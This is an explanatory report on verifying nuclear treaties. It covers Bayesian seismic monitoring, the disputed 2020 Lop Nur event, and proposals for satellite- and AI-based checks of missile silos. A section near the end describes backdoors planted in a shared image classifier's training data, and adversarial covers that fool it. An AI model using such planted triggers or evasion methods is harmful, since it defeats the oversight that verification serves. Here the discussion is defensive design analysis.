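In 2013 Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth published NET-VISA, a program for the second step, in which software turns detections into events. It looks for the set of events that best explains everything the stations recorded, using the rule

P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

The first term on the right is how plausible the events were before anyone looked at the data. Small events are far more common than large ones, and most happen where earthquakes have happened before. The program also allows a small chance of an event anywhere, since a government could set off a bomb in a place with no earthquakes.

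The second term is how likely the stations were to record what they did if those events took place. The program estimates when each wave should arrive, how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance, and how often each station reports a signal that no event caused. It can therefore count a missing detection as evidence against an event. If three distant stations have matching detections, but a closer one that had a 95% chance of detecting the event recorded nothing, the missing detection makes the proposed event about 20 times less plausible.

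The three researchers ran NET-VISA and the older program on the same data and compared both with the analysts' list. NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events. If the older program missed 40 of every 100 events, for example, NET-VISA would miss about 16. NET-VISA also found some real events the analysts had overlooked.

The comparison was probably slightly biased against NET-VISA, because the analysts started from the older program's list and were more likely to accept events on it. The improvement is therefore convincing for events in general, but nearly all of them were earthquakes. There have been too few nuclear tests since 1996 to measure the improvement for tests separately.

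NET-VISA has not replaced the older program, which still produces the automatic lists in Kitov's description. In the late 2010s the data centre began giving NET-VISA's events to its analysts as extra candidates. This is a cautious approach because an analyst checks each event before it enters the bulletin.

NET-VISA can use only signals strong enough to count as detections. Russell helped to develop a later program, described in *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017), that works on the full recordings. It can also use signals too weak to cross a station's detection threshold, which matter most when an explosion is very small.

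### Signed data that every member can use

Each station attaches a digital signature to its data, a code calculated from the recording with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has changed even one number. China can therefore confirm that nobody in Vienna or Washington altered a recording from Kazakhstan after the station signed it. The signature cannot show what made the ground shake, or that nobody interfered with the sensor.

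Member states receive both the raw data and the data centre's analysis, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes. Kitov notes that the routine processing is well documented publicly. A government that distrusts the analysis can run its own software on the same data and look for where its results differ from the centre's.

Scientists outside government have more limited access. They can get raw data for free if they sign a contract, but *Seismic and acoustic signals from the 2014 'Interstellar Meteor'* (2024) could not give readers the data it used. A member of the public who wants to check a published analysis must usually sign a contract too, or trust someone who has.

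Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that the treaty's protocol leaves member states, not the organisation, to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. This makes it easier for rivals to host stations and pay for the network, because the organisation will never accuse them of testing. But the governments making the judgement have a strong interest in the answer.

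### The accusation of February 2026

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. The United States had voiced suspicions before, but in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Liang (2026) calls this its first direct accusation that China had broken its obligations under the treaty. DiNanno said China had hidden the explosions by decoupling, or setting off each device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock.

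Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary at the State Department, gave more detail on 17 February. The Makanchi station had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT, which he placed at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and that he ruled out an earthquake or a mining blast. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that he would not say whether the United States had other intelligence about the event.

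China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The suspicion was understandable, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before describing the alleged Chinese test.

The organisation's position seemed to change. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day in question. On 17 February he said they had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18. Osugi finds the change hard to explain and suggests American officials may have been in contact with the organisation.

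A simpler explanation is that Yeaw had made the exact time public. Floyd was answering new questions from the press, and his second statement was about "the specific time of 9:18am". The two statements are also compatible, since a signal can be real but too weak to identify as an explosion. Still, a reader of the first statement could easily have concluded that the stations had recorded nothing.

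Others had also searched for evidence of the alleged test without success before they knew what time it was said to have happened. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at Middlebury College, told NPR in a story carried by Michigan Public that he had found no sign of a test in public seismic data. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in satellite images either.

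The reviewed bulletin lists only one event in the region that day, at 10:38 GMT with a magnitude of 3.87. This is probably the earthquake that the US Geological Survey recorded at the same minute, about 200 kilometres from the test site. The 09:18 signal was far weaker. Kitov considers the bulletin complete down to magnitude 4. Each step of one in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so an event of magnitude 2.75 shakes the ground about one-eighteenth as much as one of magnitude 4.

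### How much one station can show

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the 09:18 signal independently but could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Some features of the signal fit an explosion, but each has another possible explanation.

| Evidence | Why it might be a test | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong compressional waves compared with shear waves | An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction | A small earthquake can look the same from one station |
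| Two events 12 seconds apart | An explosion, then the collapse of its cavity | Two small earthquakes |
| Position | In the same part of China as Lop Nur | The estimated positions are more than 100 kilometres from the test site |
| No reported radioactive gas | Sealed rock may hold the gas in | There was no nuclear explosion |

Floyd's positions for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart. If the second event was the collapse of a cavity left by an explosion, both should have happened in the same place. The gap does not rule out a collapse, because a position estimated from a single distant station can easily be off by that much. But positions that uncertain are also poor evidence that either event happened at the test site.

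*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, claims more than this evidence supports. It places the event beneath the test site and describes two explosions whose pattern fits neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's seismology work, told NPR that a natural event was still possible. His view deserves more weight on this point because NORSAR analysed the recording itself. SWP accepts that the evidence as a whole is inconclusive.

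Seismologists are much better at telling earthquakes from nuclear tests when the event is stronger. In February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 event close to the same test site shook the ground roughly 100 times as hard as the 2020 event. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, compared recordings from several parts of central Asia and found that the event resembled earlier earthquakes more than past nuclear tests.

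How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on how rare nuclear tests are among the events detected. Kitov's more sensitive method found 30 candidate events in three days in the region around Lop Nur, or about 3,650 a year at that rate. Most came during working hours, which suggests mines and other industry. If China held one secret test there a year, the odds that a randomly chosen event was the test would be about 1 to 3,650. Even a wave pattern 20 times as common in nuclear tests as in other events would raise those odds only to about 1 to 180.

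However, American officials may not have chosen this tremor at random. If they already knew from an intercepted message that China planned a test at a certain time, the signal would be much better evidence. With ten tremors a day in the region, the chance that one falls within a given ten minutes by coincidence is only about 7%, so a signal at the expected time would multiply the odds of a test by up to 14. But if analysts searched years of recordings for anything that looked like an explosion, they were almost bound to find something.

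Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, because Yeaw would not discuss other intelligence. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, takes the claim seriously partly because he thinks secret intelligence may support it. His view is reasonable, but it requires trusting the United States about evidence that nobody else can examine.

### How large was it?

The organisation says its network can identify a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The 2020 signal was far weaker. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi, and SWP reports an American estimate of 10. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst, said in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could have produced the signal.

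These figures assume the explosion was in close contact with the rock. If China used a cavity, the true size depends on how well the cavity muffled the explosion.

| Cavity | Reduction in apparent size | True size if the signal looks like 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 tonnes |
| Long and tunnel-shaped | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tonnes |
| In hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tonnes |
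| In salt, the best result on record | 70 times | 700 tonnes |

SWP uses the third row to argue that the event was probably nuclear, because 200 to 400 tonnes is more than is used in permitted experiments with chemical explosives. The argument is partly circular, because that figure assumes somebody built a cavity to hide the explosion, and the main reason to believe this is the belief that the explosion was nuclear. Without a cavity, the estimate is 10 tonnes, an ordinary amount of chemical explosive. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) also considers it possible that American analysts mistook a conventional blast, or a permitted experiment without a chain reaction, for a nuclear test.

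Digging a cavity to hide a test would also leave evidence. Kitov estimates that hiding an explosion of about 1,000 tonnes takes a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres, which has a volume of about 33,500 cubic metres. If the volume needed is proportional to the yield, hiding 300 tonnes would mean digging out about 10,000 cubic metres of rock. Satellites have photographed new tunnels at Lop Nur, so China may have had room for a cavity there. But the shape of the space behind a tunnel entrance can't be determined from the entrance alone, and a state may dig tunnels for experiments that the treaty allows.

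The United States is still working on how to recognise muffled, or "decoupled", explosions. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to study the signals from such a blast and improve its detection software, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability*. The experiment suggests that the methods for identifying these explosions were less settled than Yeaw's confidence implied, though it does not show that the February accusation was wrong.

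### What the two sides no longer dispute

Within days, the shared data showed that a station in an international network had recorded a weak signal at 09:18. Other governments could look for the signal themselves, and NORSAR published its findings two days after Yeaw spoke. China did not have to wonder whether the United States had invented the recording, as it might have if the only evidence had come from a secret American sensor.

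The remaining dispute is about the cause, and better software would probably not resolve it. NET-VISA can identify more reliably whether several detections belong to one event, but only one station recorded this event clearly, and software cannot recover waves that no other instrument in the network picked up.

Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, which concluded that the network might be able to detect new tests of a few tonnes at a known site by comparing their signals with recordings of earlier tests there. This method depends on the new explosion being close to an old one. If China had moved to another tunnel several kilometres away, the recordings might no longer match well enough.

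### What an inspection would add

If the treaty were in force, the United States could first have asked China to explain the signal, and China would have had 48 hours to reply. The United States could also have requested an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council would have had to approve it, and they might have hesitated to approve one based on a single weak signal.

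Inspectors could look for evidence that a seismometer in Kazakhstan cannot detect. Small changes in gravity and in the ground's electrical resistance can reveal a hidden cavity, as Science describes, and so can sound waves that inspectors send into the rock. They could also sample the soil for argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion hit calcium in the rock. Finding it would be far better evidence of a nuclear test than any seismic wave, because chemical blasts and earthquakes do not produce it in such quantities.

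An inspection would need to happen soon after a test to find argon-37, because half of the gas decays every 35 days. About 3% is left after six months and practically none after six years. An inspection in July 2020 could have found the gas. By 2026, inspectors could find little more than an old cavity, which China might say it had dug for a permitted experiment.

The inspectors would also need to know where to look. The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 kilometres in any direction. The two positions Floyd gave are 59 kilometres apart, so a single inspection could not cover both, and neither is at the test site. If the inspectors found nothing, the United States could argue that they had searched the wrong area.

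Even if monitoring detected a test, states might still disagree about whether the treaty bans it. The treaty does not define an explosion, and Lewis told NPR that China and Russia may think it allows very small nuclear chain reactions. The United States holds that it bans any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Evidence of a test with a yield of several hundred tonnes would settle the question under either interpretation, but traces of a much smaller one might not.

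Osugi suggests that China could also announce large chemical explosions in advance, which the treaty encourages for those above 300 tonnes. That would help with big mining blasts, but not with this event if it was an ordinary explosion of about 10 tonnes. A lower limit would mean far more announcements, and a state could use an announced explosion as cover for a small nuclear test.

China could release its own seismic recordings without waiting for the treaty. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers that is mostly closed to foreigners, and Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, believes its recordings could settle the question. American officials might suspect that China had edited them, because the stations are outside the treaty's network and their data would not carry its signatures. But it would be difficult to fool seismologists, because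 China would have to make false recordings from dozens of stations agree with one another and with the signed recording from Makanchi.

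## Proposals to monitor missiles with satellites and software that both sides accept

China and the United States can both examine the recording of the suspected nuclear test, but no shared network records what is in another country's missile silos. American and Russian inspectors used to check in person under New START, a treaty signed in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 short-notice visits a year to the other's bases and related sites.

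Both governments suspended the visits in 2020 because of COVID-19, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia announced in August 2022 that it would not admit American inspectors, according to Daily Sabah's *Nuclear treaty's expiry signals shift for world powers* (2026), and it suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep the limits for another year. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry also ended each country's promise not to hide its missiles from the other's satellites or interfere with those satellites.

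The American government had still learned a good deal from satellites and other intelligence. In January 2026, nearly six years after the visits stopped, the State Department estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. But Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the visits had also helped intelligence agencies understand how Russian forces were organised, and this knowledge will go out of date.

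### What each side would display

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a report from the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University, proposes a replacement for on-site inspections. The United States and Russia would keep to New START's limits and resume exchanging data. Each would also put its weapons where the other's satellites could see them, which Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means".

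| Weapon | What its owner would display | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Missile in a silo | The open silo, at a time the other side chooses | Whether a cover hides a missile or an inflatable imitates one |
| Missile on a submarine | Open hatches, with the submarine surfaced in port | Whether a tube holds a missile or just a protective seal |
| Warheads on a missile | The missile's front section with its cover removed | Whether each re-entry vehicle, the cone that can carry a warhead, is nuclear or a decoy |
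| Heavy bomber | A code painted on its wings or body | Where it is when no satellite has a clear view |
| Mobile launcher | A marking, while it is at its base | How many others are out on patrol |

Software would do much of the routine monitoring. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and at night, so an algorithm could use these to count the bombers at an air base and sort them by type. When the sky cleared, a satellite with a high-resolution camera would read the codes. Morić and Korda illustrate the counting with 2020 images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, but this example does not establish how often the algorithm would be wrong.

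Radar satellites could also help monitor warhead stores. They record the exact timing of each echo, and a lorry that disturbs the ground changes that timing between one pass and the next. The owner could cover the access roads with compacted sand or lay metal chains across them so that traffic would leave clearer traces. Software would compare the passes and alert analysts to unusual activity. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses a similar method at nuclear facilities.

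How often the satellites pass matters as much as how sharp their pictures are. An American laboratory estimated that loading the SS-18, a large Russian missile, into its silo takes about 12 hours. Satellites that pass every six hours should photograph the cranes and support vehicles at work at least once, but if they pass only once a day, Russia could load the missile between two pictures.

Counting warheads is harder. Morić and Korda like commercial pictures because a government can publish them without revealing what its spy satellites can do. But the sharpest standard commercial pictures have pixels about 30 centimetres wide, so a re-entry vehicle half a metre across would span fewer than two. In pictures from American spy satellites, with pixels of 10 centimetres or less, it would span at least five. The pictures best suited to counting warheads are therefore the ones the United States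 would least want to share. Some companies sell pictures that software has sharpened to look like 15-centimetre ones, but sharpening can add detail that the camera did not record.

Morić and Korda accept that their system would at first be less likely to catch cheating than one with inspectors. It could not confirm that a re-entry vehicle contains a nuclear warhead, though it could set an upper limit on how many warheads a missile carries. They also expect it to miss small deceptions, such as secretly moving a few weapons. Elsewhere they claim that full cooperation could provide as much transparency as New START did. Their more modest assessment is more plausible, because satellites cannot take radiation measurements inside a missile base.

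The proposals leave open whose algorithm would count the missiles. Russia would have little reason to accept a count from secret American software, which it could not run itself.

### Authentic results and protected secrets

The side inspecting a weapon with a shared tool must know that the tool measured the weapon and that nobody altered the result. The side being inspected must know that the tool does not reveal secrets, such as a warhead's design. These requirements conflict because inspectors want to see everything inside the tool, while the weapon's owner wants them to see as little as possible of what it measures.

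Makers of warhead-measuring equipment have faced this problem for decades. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles used a detector that distinguished missile types by the neutrons they gave off. When a country declared an object to be a harmless decoy, New START let inspectors use a radiation detector to check that it was not nuclear, which gave them no measurement of a real warhead.

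New START inspectors counted warheads by looking at the bumps under a cover that hid the re-entry vehicles' shapes. The covers protected secrets, but Russian inspectors disliked the hard ones on the American Trident II because they worried that the missile might carry more than eight warheads.

Other designs put electronics between the detector and the inspectors, who see only a green or red light. The owner worries that the electronics might store the full measurement, and the inspectors worry that the owner might have rigged the light.

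An experiment in 2016 avoided electronics altogether. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a method that confirmed that two test objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. *ZKPs* (2020) explains the idea with photographic film:

1. The owner secretly prepares two films, each already carrying a negative of the image that a genuine warhead should produce.
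2. The inspectors decide at random which film goes behind a warhead they accept as genuine and which goes behind the one they are testing.
3. Radiation passes through both objects and adds a positive image to each negative.
4. If the objects match, both films turn an even grey, and the inspectors learn nothing else.

An owner could try to cheat by preparing one film to suit a fake warhead. Half the time, the inspectors would put that film behind the genuine warhead and see the mismatch. After ten repetitions with fresh films, the chance that the cheating goes undetected is 1 in 1,024. The inspectors still need one warhead that they already believe is genuine.

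Satellite pictures make the secrecy condition easier to meet, because the owner decides what to uncover and the camera is hundreds of kilometres away. An analyst can still estimate a re-entry vehicle's width fairly well if it spans five pixels, so Morić and Korda go too far in saying that a satellite could not measure an object's dimensions. Authenticity is harder to ensure, because the answer would come from a model with millions of weights.

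### How a jointly tested model could work

Suppose Russia has declared that 400 silos are empty. It opens each silo at an agreed time, American satellites photograph it, and a model that both countries have approved labels the picture "empty" or "loaded".

The two governments would first agree on test pictures and acceptable error rates. Each side would contribute pictures of open silos in snow, shadow and poor light, and keep some of them secret until the test so that nobody could train the model on them. If the model recognised the missile in all 300 test pictures of loaded silos, the governments could be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of missiles in pictures like those. They would also have to limit false alarms, because a rate of 1% would produce about four wrong accusations every time the model checked 400 silos.

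Each side would then examine the model, including its code, weights and training pictures, on its own computers. Each could also retrain the model on the same pictures and check whether the new version behaved the same way.

Once both sides approved the model, they would publish its cryptographic fingerprint. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight or pixel gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The United States would also publish a fingerprint of each picture as soon as its satellite took it, before anyone ran the model, so it could not later swap in a more incriminating picture or a different version of the model.

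The governments might not trust each other's formulas for calculating fingerprints. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) therefore proposes combining an American standard with a Russian one, so that the system stays secure as long as either standard does. If a file contains only a short secret, such as "loaded" or "empty", anyone can calculate the fingerprints of both words and see which one matches. Adding a long secret random number to the file prevents this.

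Both countries would then run the model on the same pictures and compare the answers. Computer chips can differ slightly in how they round numbers, which could change the label on a borderline picture, so the agreement would have to specify the arithmetic too.

After the model has assessed the silos, people would recheck a random sample by hand, using new pictures and without seeing the model's answers. Neither government should choose the sample alone. Each could pick a secret random number and publish a cryptographic hash of it, which would prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. Once both hashes were public, the governments would reveal their numbers, and the sum would determine which silos to check.

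If 10 of the 400 silos break the rules, the chance that a random sample of 30 includes at least one of them is:

1 − (390/400 × 389/399 × … × 361/371) ≈ 55%

| Silos checked | 1 of 400 breaks the rules | 10 of 400 break the rules | 40 of 400 break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 23% | 66% |
| 30 | 7.5% | 55% | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 95% | over 99% |

A 55% chance of detection is higher than New START inspections would have given in a similar case. Inspectors counted the warheads on one missile per visit, on at most ten visits a year. If they had spent all those visits on a force of 400 missiles, ten of which broke the rules, they would have had about a 23% chance of examining at least one of the ten. Repeating the sampling would raise the 55% figure, since four separate samples of 30 would include at least one violation about 96% of the time. A single illegal missile would probably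 escape detection, but in a force of that size it would matter much less than ten would.

Morić and Korda want disagreements to go to a joint commission like the one New START had. If the model classified a silo as loaded and Russia said it was empty, the commission could ask Russia to reopen it for a radar satellite. Russia might also have put a radar reflector at the bottom of each empty silo, where a missile would block it. Morić and Korda think a refusal to explain or cooperate is usually better evidence of cheating than anything inspectors find on a visit.

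### What a zero-knowledge proof adds, and what it costs

When both sides have the model and the picture, either can repeat the calculation. Otherwise, a zero-knowledge proof lets one side show that a particular model produced a particular answer from a given input while keeping the input, the model or both secret, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains.

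The United States has good reason to hide its sharpest satellite pictures. In August 2019 President Trump posted one on Twitter that showed a failed Iranian missile launch. Outside analysts used its angle and shadows to work out which spy satellite had probably taken it, and learned that such satellites could photograph details about 10 centimetres across. With a zero-knowledge proof, the United States could publish the fingerprint of a secret picture and prove that the agreed model had labelled that picture "loaded", without showing it to Russia.

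The proof would show that the agreed model produced the label, but not that the label is true. It would still be valid if the model mistook an inflatable for a missile, or if the Americans had drawn the missile into the picture before calculating the fingerprint. *ZK-IMG* (2022) partly addresses the second problem by proving which edits somebody made to a picture that carries a camera's digital signature. But the United States would own the satellite and could probably make it sign any picture. Russia would need some control over the camera, or a picture from a satellite it trusted.

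Proving that a model produced an answer takes far longer than producing the answer. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that the proof for a short piece of text took 147.7 seconds, about 1,600 times as long as the language model took to write it, on a machine with 755 gigabytes of memory.

Proofs for image classifiers can take less computation. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) reports that proving a small faked-video detector's output for one frame took about 15 seconds on a computing cluster, and checking the proof took less than a second. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports 88 seconds for a larger classifier with 15 million weights. At that speed, one machine could prove the labels for 400 silos in about ten hours, which is fast enough for a check done a few times a year.

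Proofs would take much longer for a search of a whole region. The University of Missouri team that looked for Chinese air-defence sites ran its software on 19.7 million small squares of ground. Even at 15 seconds a square, proving every answer would take one cluster more than nine years, or a thousand clusters about three and a half days. For now, proofs suit declared sites much better than searches for undeclared ones.

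Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) report in *ZKTorch* that their system produces proofs up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system. It can handle models that detect objects in 800-by-800-pixel images, though it ran on a server with four terabytes of memory. Such systems also round the model's numbers to make the proof possible, so the governments should test the rounded version of the model.

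*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method, which gains its speed by replacing standard cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about how neural networks behave. Its main preparatory step took 5.8 milliseconds, while a conventional proof for a language model took 388 seconds. The method may be good enough for a company's customers, but a nuclear rival has much more reason to look for ways to defeat it.

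### Cheating a model that both sides hold

Sharing the model would make it easier to fool, because Russia could test covers and paint patterns on its own copy until one made a loaded silo look empty. Either side might also have tampered with the training images so that the model always classifies a silo as empty if it has a certain mark on its rim.

Examining the weights might not reveal such a flaw. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts AI with older treaty equipment, whose physical measurements trained experts could check independently against objective standards. No comparable method exists for finding harmful behaviour in AI before it happens.

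To reduce the danger, each country could train a model on its own pictures, and they could run both models. A mark that Russia had planted in one model would be unlikely to work on a model that American engineers had trained separately. Any disagreement between the models would go to the commission. A cover that hid the missile completely could still defeat both models.

The random check by people is the better safeguard because it works whatever caused the model's error. If a mark hid all ten missiles from the software, analysts would still have a 55% chance of including at least one of those silos in their sample of 30. They would also have to recognise the missile, and if a cover fooled them one time in five, their chance of finding at least one missile would fall to about 46%.

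### Missiles outside the display

None of these checks covers a silo that its owner has not declared. Morić and Korda reply that silos are very hard to build in secret. Digging one for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, and in 2021 private analysts used satellite pictures to find hundreds of new silos in northern China. This argument is good for large silo fields, but the known examples cannot include any silos that went undetected.

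The reply is weaker for mobile launchers. When New START inspectors announced a visit, the base had an hour before it had to stop movements, and Russia often used that hour to drive launchers away. China disguises some of its mobile missiles as civilian lorries and keeps others in tunnels, according to a Foreign Policy article that the Bulgarian site Actualno summarised. Even if software counted the launchers on display perfectly, its estimate of the total could be poor.

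Warheads in storage are even easier to hide. Perry and Zhukov propose giving each one a "passport", a chain of fingerprints recording every move and repair. Zero-knowledge proofs would show that each new entry complied with the treaty without revealing where the warhead was. One government could also occasionally challenge the other to reveal selected old entries, which the other could not have rewritten without changing their fingerprints.

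The system relies on the inventories that both governments already keep. Perry and Zhukov argue that these are likely to be accurate, because a country that keeps false records could lose track of its own warheads. This risk makes a completely false inventory unlikely, but a government could still leave out 20 warheads and track them on paper. The project's developers showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023, but that did not test whether a rival government would accept the system.

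### Would the display help an attacker?

The Foreign Policy article raises the more basic objection that a country has good reason to hide its forces if it thinks its enemy will use openness to gain nuclear superiority. Russia and China often suspect the United States of wanting this.

The objection has limited force for silos, because they do not move and New START already required both countries to exchange the coordinates of their missile bases. Opening a silo door shows an attacker whether the silo is worth hitting, but not where it is. Other countries' satellites could also see inside, so Morić and Korda suggest keeping the display short and its time secret.

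For bombers and mobile launchers, the objection is much stronger, because moving or hiding helps them survive. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked Russian bombers parked in the open at several air bases. A painted code could help an enemy's software follow one aircraft from base to base, though it would not guide a drone. Morić and Korda would let crews remove or cover the markings on mobile launchers before going on patrol, but an enemy could still tell how many launchers were away by counting those left at the base.

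China has more to lose from such a display than Russia or the United States. It had at least 600 warheads in early 2026, according to an estimate reported in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026), while the other two had several thousand each. An enemy that located 50 of China's missiles would have found a much larger share of the force than if it had located 50 Russian or American ones.

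### What governments said in 2026

The governments have mostly been arguing about whether to have limits at all. Hours after New START expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Axios had reported that American and Russian negotiators might keep the old limits in the meantime. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* noted that the Axios report did not say whether such an arrangement would include any checks. When asked whether the two countries had agreed to keep the limits, the White House spokeswoman said, "Not to my knowledge."

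Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that arms control must include more than two countries and must not ignore violations, according to RFE/RL. He called an agreement without China "impossible". China answered that its forces were far smaller and that it would not join disarmament talks "at the current stage".

The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and that Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals. More hopefully, President Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts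 before it would negotiate.

Morić and Korda designed their proposal for periods when relations between countries are poor. It could be an informal arrangement that no parliament has to ratify and that any country can leave. They point to SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the US Senate never ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union observed it until 1986, relying largely on satellites to check each other. SALT II is a useful precedent, but American and Soviet negotiators had agreed on a detailed text, and their successors have not agreed on one.

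The United States and Russia could test a shared model before agreeing on any limits. Under New START, a country that scrapped a heavy bomber had to cut up the plane's body and leave the pieces in view of satellites for at least 60 days. Both governments presumably still have pictures of the pieces, and of the same aircraft before they were cut up. Engineers from the two countries could train a model to tell intact bombers from scrapped ones and publish its error rates, without revealing anything about the forces they have now.
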